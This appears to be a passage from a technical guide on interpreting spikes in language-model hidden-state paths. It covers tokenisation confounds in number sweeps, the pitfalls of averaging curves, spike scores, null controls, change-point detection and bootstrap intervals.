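With an exponent of 2, the response depends on squared components. In any plane, it either has a single most sensitive axis or is the same in every direction, so it cannot single out three features that lie in one plane. More generally, it has at most as many independent axes as the hidden state has dimensions, while superposition requires more features than dimensions. An exponent above 2 removes this limit.

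Rough figures for GPT-2 small show how much the size of the exponent matters. Suppose 20,000 equally sensitive features point in random directions in 768 dimensions, and the response is the sum of the components along these directions, each raised to the power $p$.

| Exponent $p$ | Total for a random push of length 1 | Total for the same push along a feature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 27 |
| 2.3 | 10.8 | 11.8 |
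| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

At an exponent of 2.3, a feature would hardly stand out from the background of other features. But that background distorts the fit, which accounts for only two directions at a time. With these figures, if the true exponent were 3, the fit would give about 2.3 for an even blend. The distortion would be smaller in Gemma-2-9B, which has 3,584 dimensions, unless it also has many more features.

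Imperfect directions have a similar effect. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's toy network, the true features gave exponents of 3 to 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to those features gave exponents of 2.3 to 2.6, close to the values in the language models. The researchers put little weight on the exact numbers because the toy network has only two layers and an unusual activation function.

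A high exponent alone doesn't show that a direction is a feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise the exponent and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. Ferreira da Silva later tested directions from the J-lens, an Anthropic method that assigns a direction to each token, in Qwen3.6-27B. These directions lacked the exponent expected of features, although contrastive directions in the same model had it. Because the J-lens otherwise seems to work well, he lowered his confidence in both the J-lens and the exponent test.

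A preliminary experiment, *In search of natural features*, looks for error correction inside a single MLP of GPT-2 small. It scores each direction by how much more the MLP amplifies large components along it than small ones, as a noise gate does with sound. Sparse autoencoder features scored higher than ordinary hidden states. But searches for the highest-scoring directions, started from more than 100,000 tokens, all ended at one of four directions. These were most strongly associated with the word "the", blank spaces, the middles of words and abstract nouns. If the score does measure error correction, the directions that the MLP corrects most are much broader than the concepts in the June experiment.

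Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that learned robustness or a return to the manifold could produce plateaus. Their exponents show that the models respond differently to some directions than to blends of them, but not that interference is the reason. The experiment also didn't separate the MLPs from attention, so it doesn't show that the MLPs are responsible. Comparing the exponents for the same directions at each anchor, instead of taking the median over all 30, could help separate two of the explanations. Fixed linear features should give similar exponents at every anchor, while a curved manifold could make them vary from one text to another.

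## Can a spike come from the tokeniser or the spelling of the input?

The texts in a sweep can be evenly spaced in meaning but differ unevenly in spelling and tokens. A spike can therefore appear at a step where the meaning changes no more than usual. The hidden state does move further at that step, but the cause may be the change in spelling or tokens.

### What changes between 9 and 10

The step from 9 to 10 adds one to the number, just like the step from 8 to 9, but it also adds a character and, in many models, a token. An extra token moves every later word along by one position. In "Approximately 10 cases were observed", the word "cases" is then further from "Approximately" than in the version with 9, and later words have one more token to attend to. These differences can change the hidden state at the end of the sentence, as can the number itself.

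Tokenisers differ in how many digits a number can have before it needs another token. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen and early Llama models split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have one token for every number of up to three digits. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) used a token-counting service to test two closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The strings "3", "33" and "333" took the same number of tokens, and the count rose at four digits.

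| Token count | 9 to 10 | 99 to 100 | 999 to 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
| Mistral 7B, Phi 3.5 mini (with a token for the space) | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
| Llama 3 | no change | no change | 1 to 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Fable 5.1 | no change | no change | one more |

Even when all the inputs have the same number of tokens, some steps change more tokens than others. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1009 into "100" and "9", and 1010 into "101" and "0". Both tokens change between 1009 and 1010, but only the second changes between 1008 and 1009. With a tokeniser that splits numbers into single digits, both tokens likewise change between 19 and 20.

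A number's spelling also affects models that read the whole number as one token. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained simple classifiers on GPT-2's embeddings of such numbers. The classifiers recovered the last digit almost perfectly, but predicted the remainder after division by 3 or 7 no better than chance.

In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with logarithmic distance, which is the difference between the numbers' logarithms, and with edit distance, which is the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. Edit distance is 1 from 8 to 9, 2 from 9 to 10 and 3 from 99 to 100. On average, logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, edit distance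 alone 21%, and the two together 73%. The researchers chose this range of numbers to keep tokenisation from affecting the result, so the influence of spelling doesn't depend on a change in token count.

### Splitting the same text differently

Keeping the text fixed and changing only its tokens isolates the tokeniser's effect. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) did this with words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as single tokens. They ran each word whole and in two pieces, then compared the hidden states at its last token in the second-to-last layer. When they split the words after "fo", the cosine similarity was 0.94 for "folder" but only 0.51 for "food" (a cosine distance of 0.49).

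These differences affected the model's predictions. For the fifth of words with the highest similarity, the split and whole versions had the same top next-token prediction 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth. Splitting "advanced" after "ad" hardly changed the predictions, but when the split came before the final "d", the model predicted "raft", apparently treating "d" as the start of a new word.

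Models join the pieces of a split word mostly in their early layers. Attention carries information from the first piece to the last, and the MLP combines it with the last piece's embedding. Across twelve models, this took 1 to 5 layers in those with rotary position encoding, which Llama uses, and 5 to 10 in those with an older kind. A spike that appears after the first layer and is gone by the tenth therefore probably comes from the split, but a longer-lasting one could too, because models never join the pieces of some words.

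Matching token counts doesn't remove the problem. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, gave models randomly chosen splits of the same text in 27 languages. Relative to the normal split, accuracy fell by 24% in Llama 3.1 8B, 11% in Qwen3 8B and 10% in Gemma 3 12B. When they repeated one of the six tasks using only splits within 5% of the normal split's length, most of the gap remained. The last token's final hidden state also became less useful for matching sentences with their translations.

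English is more robust to changes in tokenisation. Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93% of its performance on 20 benchmarks when they split the text into tokens at random. But accuracy is a coarse measure, because a model can still answer correctly when its hidden state has moved a long way.

Sweeps over punctuation or spacing have the same weakness. In *TokDrift*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) added a space between a full stop and "factorial" in a piece of code, which doesn't change what the code does. The tokens changed from ".factor" and "ial" to "." and " factorial", and the model's translation of the code changed from wrong to right.

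### Boundaries at 10 and 100

Cacioli tested whether such changes in form leave a boundary in hidden states. He used five instruction-tuned models and the base version of Llama 3, with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. For each whole number from 4 to 20, he averaged the hidden states over four differently worded carrier sentences containing that number. He then computed the cosine distance between the averages for every pair of numbers in each layer, and did the same for 13 numbers from 70 to 130.

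He compared these distances with the two predictions described at the start. The continuous prediction uses logarithms alone, and the boundary prediction also adds 1 when the digit counts differ. He scored each by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the prediction puts all the pairs in the right order. The boundary prediction did better in every layer he had chosen for the main analysis, roughly the later half of each model. L2 distances gave the same result.

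| Model | Extra token at 10 and 100? | Gain in correlation at 10 | Gain at 100 | Gain at 150 (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | No | 0.023 | 0.319 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3 8B base | No | 0.032 | 0.305 | 0.016 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.035 | 0.162 | 0.012 |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.042 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | 0.063 | 0.279 | 0.016 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | Yes | 0.087 | 0.476 | 0.012 |

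Cacioli also placed the extra distance at 15, where the number's form doesn't change. The continuous prediction did better there in all six models.

Llama 3 shows the effect even though neither step adds a token, so a change in token count isn't necessary for it. Cacioli suggests that extra tokens amplify the boundary. In one passage he attributes the larger gains at 100 to an increase in tokens in every tokeniser, but his token counts show no increase for Llama 3, whose gain grew the most in proportion.

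Cacioli ran two further controls to test meaning and order. For temperatures from −20 to 100°C, he put the boundary between cold and hot at about 22°C. The boundary prediction did worse than the continuous one in all six models, by 0.009 to 0.069. He also replaced the numbers with invented words such as "glorp" and "blicket". The gain was −0.023 to 0.004 without information about the words' order, and 0.004 to 0.017 when a preamble gave the order.

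### How large is the boundary?

Cacioli fixed the boost at 1 in advance, so the boundary prediction has no extra freedom to fit the data. But Spearman correlation uses only the order of the distances, and a boost of 1 puts every pair that crosses the boundary further apart than every pair that doesn't. The most distant pair on the same side of the boundary is 4 and 9, with a logarithmic distance of 0.81, while the closest pair across it, 9 and 10, gets 1.105 with the boost. Any boost above about 0.71 would give the same order and therefore the same score, so the gain doesn't measure the size of the jump.

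The step distances are more informative. The L2 step from 9 to 10 was 1.42 times the average of the other steps in Phi and 2.29 times in Mistral, with the other models in between. At 15, the ratio was between 0.92 and 1.07. A purely logarithmic scale would give a ratio of 1.05 at 10, while a boost of 1 would give 11. The measured ratios at 10 are much closer to the logarithmic value. The path is fairly gradual with a larger step at 10, unlike the toy staircase, whose large step was 34 times the others.

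The larger gains at 100 also don't show that the jump is larger there. Logarithmic distances reach only 0.62 between 70 and 130, compared with 1.61 between 4 and 20, so a jump of the same size would reorder many more pairs in the range around 100. The continuous prediction also had less room for improvement at 10, where its best correlation in Llama 3 8B Instruct was 0.92, compared with 0.44 at 100.

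For some models, the gain at 10 is hardly larger than the gain at an arbitrary position. Llama 3 8B Instruct gained 0.023 at 10 and 0.017 at 150, where the number's form doesn't change. Cacioli acknowledges that 150 is not a clean control and suggests that the effect of 100 may extend to it. The control at 15 and the step ratios are better evidence for a boundary at 10 than the gain alone.

The controls also don't test a change of first digit, because their numbers, 11 to 19 and 130 to 170, all start with 1. Numbers from 70 to 99 start with 7, 8 or 9, while those from 100 to 130 start with 1, so the boundary at 100 could come partly from the change in first digit. This is plausible given how much edit distance affected the similarity ratings. A sweep from 170 to 230 would test this, since the first digit changes at 200 but the digit count stays the same.

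Over a wide range of numbers, digit count matters, but much less than the size of the number. In another study by Cacioli, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), which used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, logarithmic distance explained 55 to 63% of the variation in hidden-state distance, while digit count explained 8 to 15%.

### Can meaning produce a boundary?

Finding no boundary between cold and hot is weak evidence that meaning never produces one. People disagree about where hot begins, and Cacioli recommends testing a sharper category, such as singular and plural. The temperature range also includes minus signs and changes in digit count, which could hide a small effect at 22°C. The boost is also so large that a model with a slight boundary would still fit the continuous prediction better.

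The results hint at such an effect. In Qwen, the boundary prediction lost by only 0.009 at the hot/cold boundary, compared with 0.063 at 43°C, a control temperature with no special meaning. Mistral, Gemma and Phi showed smaller differences in the same direction, but the two Llama models didn't. The control covered a narrower range of temperatures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A model can have a boundary in its hidden states without being able to name the category. When Cacioli asked models whether a number had one digit or two, Gemma's answer switched exactly at 10 and Qwen's at 11 or 12. Llama, Mistral and Phi never switched reliably, although their hidden states had a boundary. He concludes that the form of the input can create a boundary even when the model has no explicit knowledge of the category.

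The wrong answers may be due more to how the questions were asked than to gaps in the models' knowledge. In the *Weber's Law* study, one version of Mistral scored 50% when asked which of two numbers was larger, because it favoured one answer position. The same version scored at least 99.9% on a similar question in the categorical perception study.

Cacioli also tested whether Llama 3 8B Instruct uses the boundary. While the model compared two numbers, he pushed its hidden states along the direction that best separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. At layer 5, this changed the gap between the two answers' logits by 0.62, about 70 times the effect of an equally long push in a random direction. At layer 16, the change was only 0.018, although the boundary is clearer in the distances there. He takes this to mean that the layers where the boundary is clearest are not the ones doing the comparison.

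The drop may partly come from the size of the push. Cacioli scaled the push by a classifier's weights, which tend to be smaller where the two groups lie further apart, and hidden states tend to grow longer with depth. The effect of random pushes also fell, from 0.009 to 0.002. Even at layer 16, the chosen direction had about 11 times the effect of a random one, so the boundary may still have some influence there.

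### An earlier test based on outputs

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, looked for boundaries in the text a model generates. The title borrows a term from physics for an abrupt change in a system. They varied a number $T$ in the prompt and compared the outputs for the $L$ values just below each point with those for the $L$ values just above it. Their main measure was

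$$D = \frac{1}{2L}\sum_{i}\sum_{T\in\sigma_i}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(\cdot\mid T)}\big[\,2P(\sigma_i\mid x)-1\,\big],$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the group of values on the left or the right, and $P(\sigma_i\mid x)$ is the probability that an output $x$ came from that group. $D$ is 0 if the two groups give identical outputs and 1 if the output always reveals the group. If a model answers "True" 10% of the time on the left and 90% on the right, and otherwise answers "False", $D$ is 0.64.

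They used the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" and sampled 10,280 outputs of ten tokens for each value of $T$. With $L = 3$, $D$ had a clear peak around 42 in Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B, both tuned to follow instructions or chat. It was flat in the base versions of Mistral and Llama 3 and in Pythia, a family of openly documented base models. Nothing about the spelling changes abruptly at 42, so this boundary comes from the meaning of the question. However, the boundary is in the output, where a switch is likely because the question has two possible answers.

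The width of such a peak depends on $L$. If the answer switched completely between two values, $D$ with $L = 3$ would be 1 at the switch, 0.5 one step away and 0.2 two steps away. A broad peak is therefore not evidence of a gradual change.

When the prompt was only the number, all the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021. Their tokeniser encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token, but 2021 and the numbers just above it as two. Arnold and colleagues suggest that this caused the peak. The Llama and Mistral models, which tokenise numbers by fixed rules, had no peak there.

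Pythia's peak could also come from the end of its training data, around 2020. Arnold and colleagues give this explanation for a smaller peak around 2023 and 2024 in Mistral and the base version of Llama 3. This cause is related to the tokeniser, since tokenisers of this kind give single tokens to strings that are common in their training text, and years after 2020 were still rare. Giving Pythia the number 2020 as two tokens would help to separate the two causes. If the tokeniser is responsible, the output for 2020 should become more like the output for 2021.

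Arnold and colleagues compared versions of Pythia from successive points in training and found that, with $L = 1$, some peaks came from a single version whose outputs differed from those before and after it. A text sweep can have the same problem at a round or famous number. If 100 is the only unusual value, the steps into and out of it are both long, but the hidden states for 99 and 101 are close together, whereas at a boundary they would be far apart.

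### Controls for a text sweep

Before interpreting a spike, the experimenter should record the tokens of every input and the token position from which the hidden state is taken. Marking each change in token count on the plot shows whether a spike coincides with one. Few papers provide this information. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that only about 10% reported how their models split numbers. For closed models, a token-counting service may give the number of tokens but not where the text is split.

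The simplest way to match token counts is to stay within a range where they don't change, such as 10 to 99. To study the step from 9 to 10, the experimenter can write 9 as "09", which keeps the character count constant, and the token count too in models that split numbers into digits. Since "09" is an unusual way to write a quantity, the whole sweep needs leading zeros. If the number ends the sentence and the hidden state is read there, no later words can shift position.

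If the model's vocabulary allows it, the experimenter can also run the same sweep with the numbers split into tokens in two different ways. Llama 3's tokeniser normally encodes 99 and 100 as one token each, but the experimenter can also enter them digit by digit, as two and three tokens. If splitting the digits increases the step from 99 to 100 more than it increases the ordinary steps, the extra token contributes to that step. The unusual split must apply to every number in the sweep, because models tend to treat such splits as misspellings.

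This control can't remove the tokeniser's effect on training. Baeumel and colleagues trained small models to add three-digit numbers, with the question and the answer each written either as whole numbers or digit by digit. Just before the answer, the hidden states of models that answered in whole numbers contained all three digits of the result, while those of models that answered digit by digit contained only the first digit they had to produce. How the question was split made little difference. Llama 3 and Gemma may therefore represent numbers differently even when both receive single digits.

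Non-boundary steps used for comparison should match the suspected boundary in everything except the property being tested. A step such as 14 to 15 is a weak comparison for 99 to 100, because it changes only one digit and 99 to 100 changes them all. The steps from 89 to 90 and from 199 to 200 are stricter comparisons, because every digit changes but the digit count stays the same. Writing the numbers as words removes the change in digit count between 9 and 10, since "nine" and "ten" are both single words. If the spike at 10 remains, digit count can't be the whole explanation, although the number of tokens may vary irregularly from word to word.

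Finally, the carrier text should also vary in what the number represents. An experimenter could run one sweep in which the number is a quantity, such as a count of cases, and another in which it is a label, such as a bus route. A spike caused by spelling should be larger for the label. Marjieh and colleagues found that edit distance alone explained 31% of the variance in similarity ratings when the prompt marked the numbers as strings, but 16% when it marked them as integers. Logarithmic distance explained 41% for strings and 65% for integers.

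## How can a spike be told from ordinary variation across many pairs of inputs?

A spike on one path is weak evidence of a boundary, because every path has a largest step. To judge whether a spike is unusual, an experimenter needs to score many pairs of inputs in the same way and compare them with a set where no spike should appear. Averaging the curves, the most obvious way to combine many paths, can make the jumps disappear.

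### What averaging hides

Suppose the relative distance on each of ten paths jumps from 0 to 1 in a single step, with the jumps at α = 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. On a grid with a spacing of 0.1, exactly one path jumps in each interval, so the mean rises by 0.1 each time. The mean curve is a straight line with a slope of 1, the same as for ten paths that change evenly, although each path has a slope of 10 in the interval where it jumps and 0 elsewhere.

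The median curve stays steep, but it rises from 0 to 1 between α = 0.4 and 0.6 even though not all ten paths jump near the middle.

Psychologists studying learning met this problem long ago. *Slow or sudden*, a review of animal experiments, traces the warning against group averages to Krechevsky in the 1930s. Many animals go from novice to expert quickly but at different times, so their average improves slowly. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites a later warning by Estes that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same mean curve.

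Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, likewise argue that a language model's average error falls smoothly during training because it combines many sudden improvements at different times. They grouped training examples whose errors fell at similar times, and then also split each example's error by the direction in which the model's parameters were moving. In a small model trained on addition, the first method recovered digit positions, and the second also recovered the skill of carrying. An experimenter could similarly group input paths by the shape of their drift curves before averaging.

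A curve with typical parameters can differ from the average of all the curves. Burger, van der Merwe and Lesaffre (2026), in *Population-average trajectories and slopes in smooth random changepoint mixed models*, studied virus levels in 46 HIV patients, which fell fast after treatment began and then levelled off. The estimated turning point for individual patients ranged from 0.25 to 2.45 months. The average curve turned more gradually than the curve of a patient with average parameters. A plot should therefore state whether it shows a typical path or the average of all paths.

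### Summarise each path first

The simplest remedy is to compute each path's maximum slope before taking the median. In the example with ten jumps, each path has a maximum slope of 10, so the median is also 10. Janiak and colleagues used this method alongside their median curves. They point out that if jump positions drew closer together during training, the median curves would change but the maximum slopes would not. Their maximum slopes for Qwen2-0.5B have a long right tail, so the median and quartiles describe them better than a mean, which a few very steep paths could dominate.

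Another remedy is to align the paths. The experimenter finds the steepest step on each path, shifts the curves so that these steps coincide, and averages them. This preserves the shape of a boundary, but it also creates a peak when the paths have no boundary. Suppose the 49 step distances on each such path are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The largest of the 49 is about 1.45 on average, so the aligned mean has a peak of about 1.45 in the centre and is flat at about 0.99 on both sides.

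*Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2024) analyses an extreme case of this error. Shifting images of pure noise to match a photograph of Einstein as closely as possible, then averaging them, produces an image that resembles Einstein. The effect was central to a dispute over a published structure of an HIV molecule. An experimenter studying input paths needs to align the comparison paths in the same way, so that they get the same artificial peak. The experimenter can also align the paths at a point chosen without looking at the step distances, such as the α at which the model's top next-word prediction changes.

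### Three spike scores

Let $d_1, \dots, d_N$ be the step distances on an evenly spaced path. Three scores measure how concentrated the movement is:

- The peak-to-median ratio is the largest $d_k$ divided by the median $d_k$.
- The top share is the sum of the largest 10% of the steps divided by the sum of all steps.
- The 80% width is the stretch of α between the points where the path has covered 10% and 90% of its total length.

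The toy paths have only nine steps, so the largest step counts as the top 10%. On the staircase path with one 74-degree jump, the peak-to-median ratio is 1.204/0.0349, or 34, as given earlier. The steps add up to 1.483, so the top share is 1.204/1.483, or 81%.

| Toy path | Peak-to-median ratio | Top share | 80% width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | 11% | 0.80 |
| One jump | 34 | 81% | 0.11 |
| Two jumps | 19 | 42% | 0.53 |

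The ratio has a precedent in "breakthroughness", a score for sudden gains in ability as language models get larger. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses this score to find abrupt curves. Breakthroughness divides the range of a curve by a median of its step sizes, so, like the ratio, it grows when the flat parts get flatter. The top share is less sensitive to this. In the earlier variant of the staircase with an 82-degree jump, the ratio more than doubles, but the top share rises only from 81% to 90%.

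The 80% width is the easiest score to interpret, and Burger and colleagues use a similar 10%-to-90% width for the turn in a patient's curve. But the 80% width depends on where the jump is. If the 74-degree jump came first on the staircase path instead of fifth, the width would rise from 0.11 to 0.51. Using the shortest stretch that contains 80% of the length avoids this dependence. Neither version works well for paths with several jumps, since the stretch has to include the plateaus between them.

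Like other normalised scores, all three ignore the size of the movement, so the path's total length belongs next to them.

### What should the scores be compared with?

A null comparison repeats the whole analysis on a case without the suspected cause of the spike. Each kind of null comparison removes a different cause.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy of the model | Architecture, texts and method | Whether training produced the spike |
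| Paraphrase pairs | Model and method | Whether the spike depends on a change in meaning |
| Random direction of equal size | Model, first text and distance moved | Whether the destination matters |
| Reordered steps | Every step length on the path | Whether the spike's location is unusual |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for comparing results with those from untrained copies of a model. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in the brain scan of a dead salmon. The paper reports on simple classifiers trained to detect from BERT's hidden states whether a film review was positive. They did better than chance at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

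To compare a model with $B$ untrained copies, the paper uses

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high as the model}}{B+1}.$$

The smallest value this formula can give is 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100. For input paths, the score in the formula should summarize all the pairs, as the median top share does. Running 1,000 pairs through one untrained copy gives only one null result, because all the paths share the same random weights. If the experimenter searched 24 layers for the largest spike, each copy needs the same search.

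A trained model will easily differ from an untrained copy, since training changes almost everything about a model. The path also differs in the untrained copy, because the two texts' hidden states will be a different distance apart. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests milder comparisons, such as partly trained models and models with only some layers randomised. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the layers after them would preserve the starting points of an embedding path and show what the layers have learned to do with it.

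Paraphrase pairs can be run through the same trained model as the main pairs, but they differ little in meaning. "The film was awful" and "The film was terrible" differ in their last word but need similar continuations. The paraphrases' starting vectors should be about as far apart as those of the main pairs, so that path length doesn't explain the result. The 95th percentile of the paraphrase scores can then serve as the spike threshold. About 50 of 1,000 main pairs would exceed it even if they behaved like the paraphrases, so only a clearly larger number is evidence of an effect.

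A random direction replaces the second text's hidden state $b$ with a random vector as far from $a$ as $b$ is. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) gives a formula for a noisy state with a fixed length and a chosen angle to the original. A small change adapts it to this purpose:

$$r = \lVert b\rVert\left(c\,\hat a + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;\hat u\right),$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of $a$ and $b$, $\hat a$ is $a$ scaled to length one, and $\hat u$ is a random direction at right angles to $a$. The vector $r$ then has the same length as $b$ and the same angle to $a$, so it is also the same distance away. The paper used its own version to test patches that had succeeded in Llama 3.1 8B. With a completely random direction, 20.7% of them still succeeded, so a successful patch doesn't always depend on the content of the patched state.

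How the experimenter draws $\hat u$ matters too. Lee and Heimersheim found that directions drawn uniformly from the whole space changed GPT-2's output less than directions between two random states drawn with the covariance of real states. A covariance-matched direction is therefore a fairer control than a uniform one, which is weak.

*BUMP* (2026) mixed the weights of two trained image classifiers, rather than hidden states, and found that accuracy rose briefly partway along the paths between them. As a control, it followed paths from a trained model towards random weights. The rise was absent or negligible there, which links it to the second trained model rather than to movement away from the first.

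Reordering the steps of a path doesn't change their lengths, so the peak-to-median ratio and top share stay the same. Reordering can therefore test only where a spike occurs, for example whether spikes coincide with a change in the predicted word more often than they would by chance.

Even this test is easy to pass on a fine grid, because neighbouring steps there usually have similar lengths and reordering destroys that smoothness. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) rejected shuffling for this reason when they looked for physical quantities inside networks that solve equations. Every quantity they tested passed easily because it varied smoothly, so they compared their results with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations instead. To test the location of a spike, one can shift the whole profile by a random amount, wrapping the end round to the beginning,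 which keeps nearly all neighbouring steps together.

### Finding several jumps

If a path has only one boundary, its position is easy to find. Kangaslahti and colleagues pick the point where a curve's change over the next few steps most exceeds its change over the previous few. This point marks the start of a jump, but the rule returns one for every curve, including one that changes perfectly evenly. Paths with an unknown number of jumps need change-point detection, which divides a sequence into segments and determines how many to use.

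Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, describe a standard method called optimal partitioning. It finds the division with the lowest total of

$$\sum_{\text{segments}} C(\text{segment}) + \beta m,$$

where $m$ is the number of change points and $\beta$ is the penalty for each one. A common choice for the cost $C$ is the sum of squared deviations from the segment's mean. For a sequence $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the method works as follows.

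1. Set $F(0) = -\beta$.
2. For $s = 1$, calculate $F(t) + C(y_{t+1}, \dots, y_s) + \beta$ for every $t$ from 0 to $s-1$. Save the lowest value as $F(s)$, along with the $t$ that produced it.
3. Repeat step 2 for $s = 2, 3, \dots, n$, reusing the earlier values of $F$.
4. Start at $n$ and follow the saved values of $t$ back to 0. The positions visited in between are the change points.

Killick and colleagues' algorithm, PELT, gives the same answer faster by discarding any $t$ that can no longer be the best choice. A path of 49 steps has only 1,225 possible segments, so PELT is unnecessary.

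Suppose the step distances are 1, 1, 7 and 1. Without a change point, the total squared error around the mean is 27. With change points on both sides of the 7, the error within segments is 0 and the penalty is $2\beta$, so the method isolates the spike if $\beta$ is below 13.5. Binary segmentation, a popular approximate method, adds one change point at a time. At $\beta = 10$ it finds no change point here, because the best single split lowers the squared error by only 9.

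The method assumes that each segment is flat, so it can mistake a steady rise in drift for a jump. If the drift rises evenly through 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, the cost is 62.5 without a change point and 15.6 with one, so at $\beta = 20$ the method would report a jump. *Change-point regression with a smooth additive disturbance* (2021) reports a related weakness in simulations, where PELT was less accurate than a method that also models smooth variation once that variation was large enough. Using step distances instead of drift avoids false jumps on even paths, since the step distances are all equal (2.5 in this example). A wide boundary may still appear as several neighbouring segments with raised steps, which the experimenter should count as one jump.

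Truong, Oudre and Vayatis (2018) explain in *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* that too small a penalty turns noise into change points, while too large a penalty leaves only the biggest changes or none. Common formulas set the penalty $\beta$ at $2p$ (AIC) or $p \log n$ (BIC), where $p$ is the number of parameters each change point adds and $n$ is the number of steps. Each change point adds a new mean and a new position, so $p$ is 2, and the penalty for 49 steps is 4 under AIC or 7.8 under BIC. These values assume that the experimenter has divided the squared deviations by the noise variance.

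A model normally gives the same hidden state whenever it runs on the same input, so most of the variation along a path is not random noise. Choosing the penalty from data is therefore safer, for example by setting it so that the method finds a jump on only 5% of paraphrase paths. The experimenter can also try a range of penalties and trust the jumps that appear under most of them.

If theory predicts where the jumps should be, an experimenter can score the detected jumps with Truong and colleagues' accuracy measures. Suppose the experimenter expects jumps at 10 and 100 in a number sweep, and the method detects jumps at 10, 64 and 100. Precision, the share of detected jumps that were expected, is 2/3. Recall, the share of expected jumps that were detected, is 1. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.8.

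### A full run

The reported intervals should come from resampling pairs, a procedure called the bootstrap. The experimenter draws as many pairs as the original sample had, allowing repeats, recalculates the results and does this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each pair has to keep all of its steps, because neighbouring steps are not independent. Treating the 49 steps of every path as separate observations could make the interval about seven times too narrow, and a finer grid would narrow it further without adding any new texts. The experimenter should resample pairs that share a text or a template as a group.

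The pseudocode below is for mixed vectors. A text sweep uses the intermediate texts instead of the mixtures and omits the random-direction control.

```
fix in advance: model, patch layer, recorded layer, N steps, scores
draw n main pairs and n paraphrase pairs, using each text once
set beta so that 5% of a separate set of paraphrase paths have a jump

for each pair (text 1, text 2):
    a, b = hidden states of the two texts at the patch layer
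    r    = random vector with b's length and b's angle to a
    for each endpoint e in {b, r}:
        for k = 0 to N:
            x[k] = mixture of a and e at alpha = k/N
            h[k] = recorded state when text 1 runs with x[k] patched in
        d[k] = L2 distance from h[k-1] to h[k], for k = 1 to N
        save total length, peak/median, top share, 80% width
        save jumps = change_points(d, beta)

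repeat the main pairs on M untrained copies of the model
p = (1 + copies whose median score >= the model's) / (M + 1)

summary(main, paraphrase):
    median of each score on the main paths to b
    median difference between the paths to b and to r, pair by pair
    share of main paths above the paraphrases' 95th percentile
    share of main paths with 0, 1, 2 or more jumps

repeat 1,000 times:
    redraw n main pairs and n paraphrase pairs, with repeats
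    store summary(redrawn main, redrawn paraphrase)

report summary(original pairs), p, and for each summary value
    the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the stored values
```

These intervals account for variation from the choice of pairs but not from the training of the model. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on the same data from hundreds of random starting points. At some model sizes, the results fell into two separate groups, one successful and one not. If boundaries in hidden states vary as much between training runs, a narrow interval from 1,000 pairs would still describe only one model. A claim about an architecture or a model size therefore needs several independently trained models, with the interval calculated by resampling both models and pairs.

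## When is a spike a true discontinuity or a phase transition?

A spike shows that the hidden state moved a long way between two neighbouring grid points, but not whether it changed continuously or jumped. In a standard transformer with exact arithmetic, the change is always continuous. True jumps can come from routing tokens between experts, from rounding, and from readouts such as generated text. Calling a spike a phase transition is a stronger claim, because it concerns what happens as models grow.

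### Why a standard transformer has no jumps

A dense transformer runs every part of each layer on every token. Its output is a continuous function of its input vectors, meaning that a small enough change in the input can only produce a small change in the output. Only a division by zero could break continuity. The softmax in attention divides by a sum of exponentials, which is always positive. Normalisation divides by the size of the hidden state, which could be zero, so programmers add a small constant to the divisor.

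The small constant under the square root in RMSNorm can turn a true jump into a steep but continuous change. In the extreme case where $b = -a$, linear mixing passes through zero at α = 0.5, and RMSNorm without the constant would jump there from one direction to its opposite. If the coordinates of $a$ have a root mean square of 1 and the constant is 0.00001, the normalised state changes continuously, but it covers 90% of its range within 0.7% of the path. On a 50-point grid, this would look the same as a jump.

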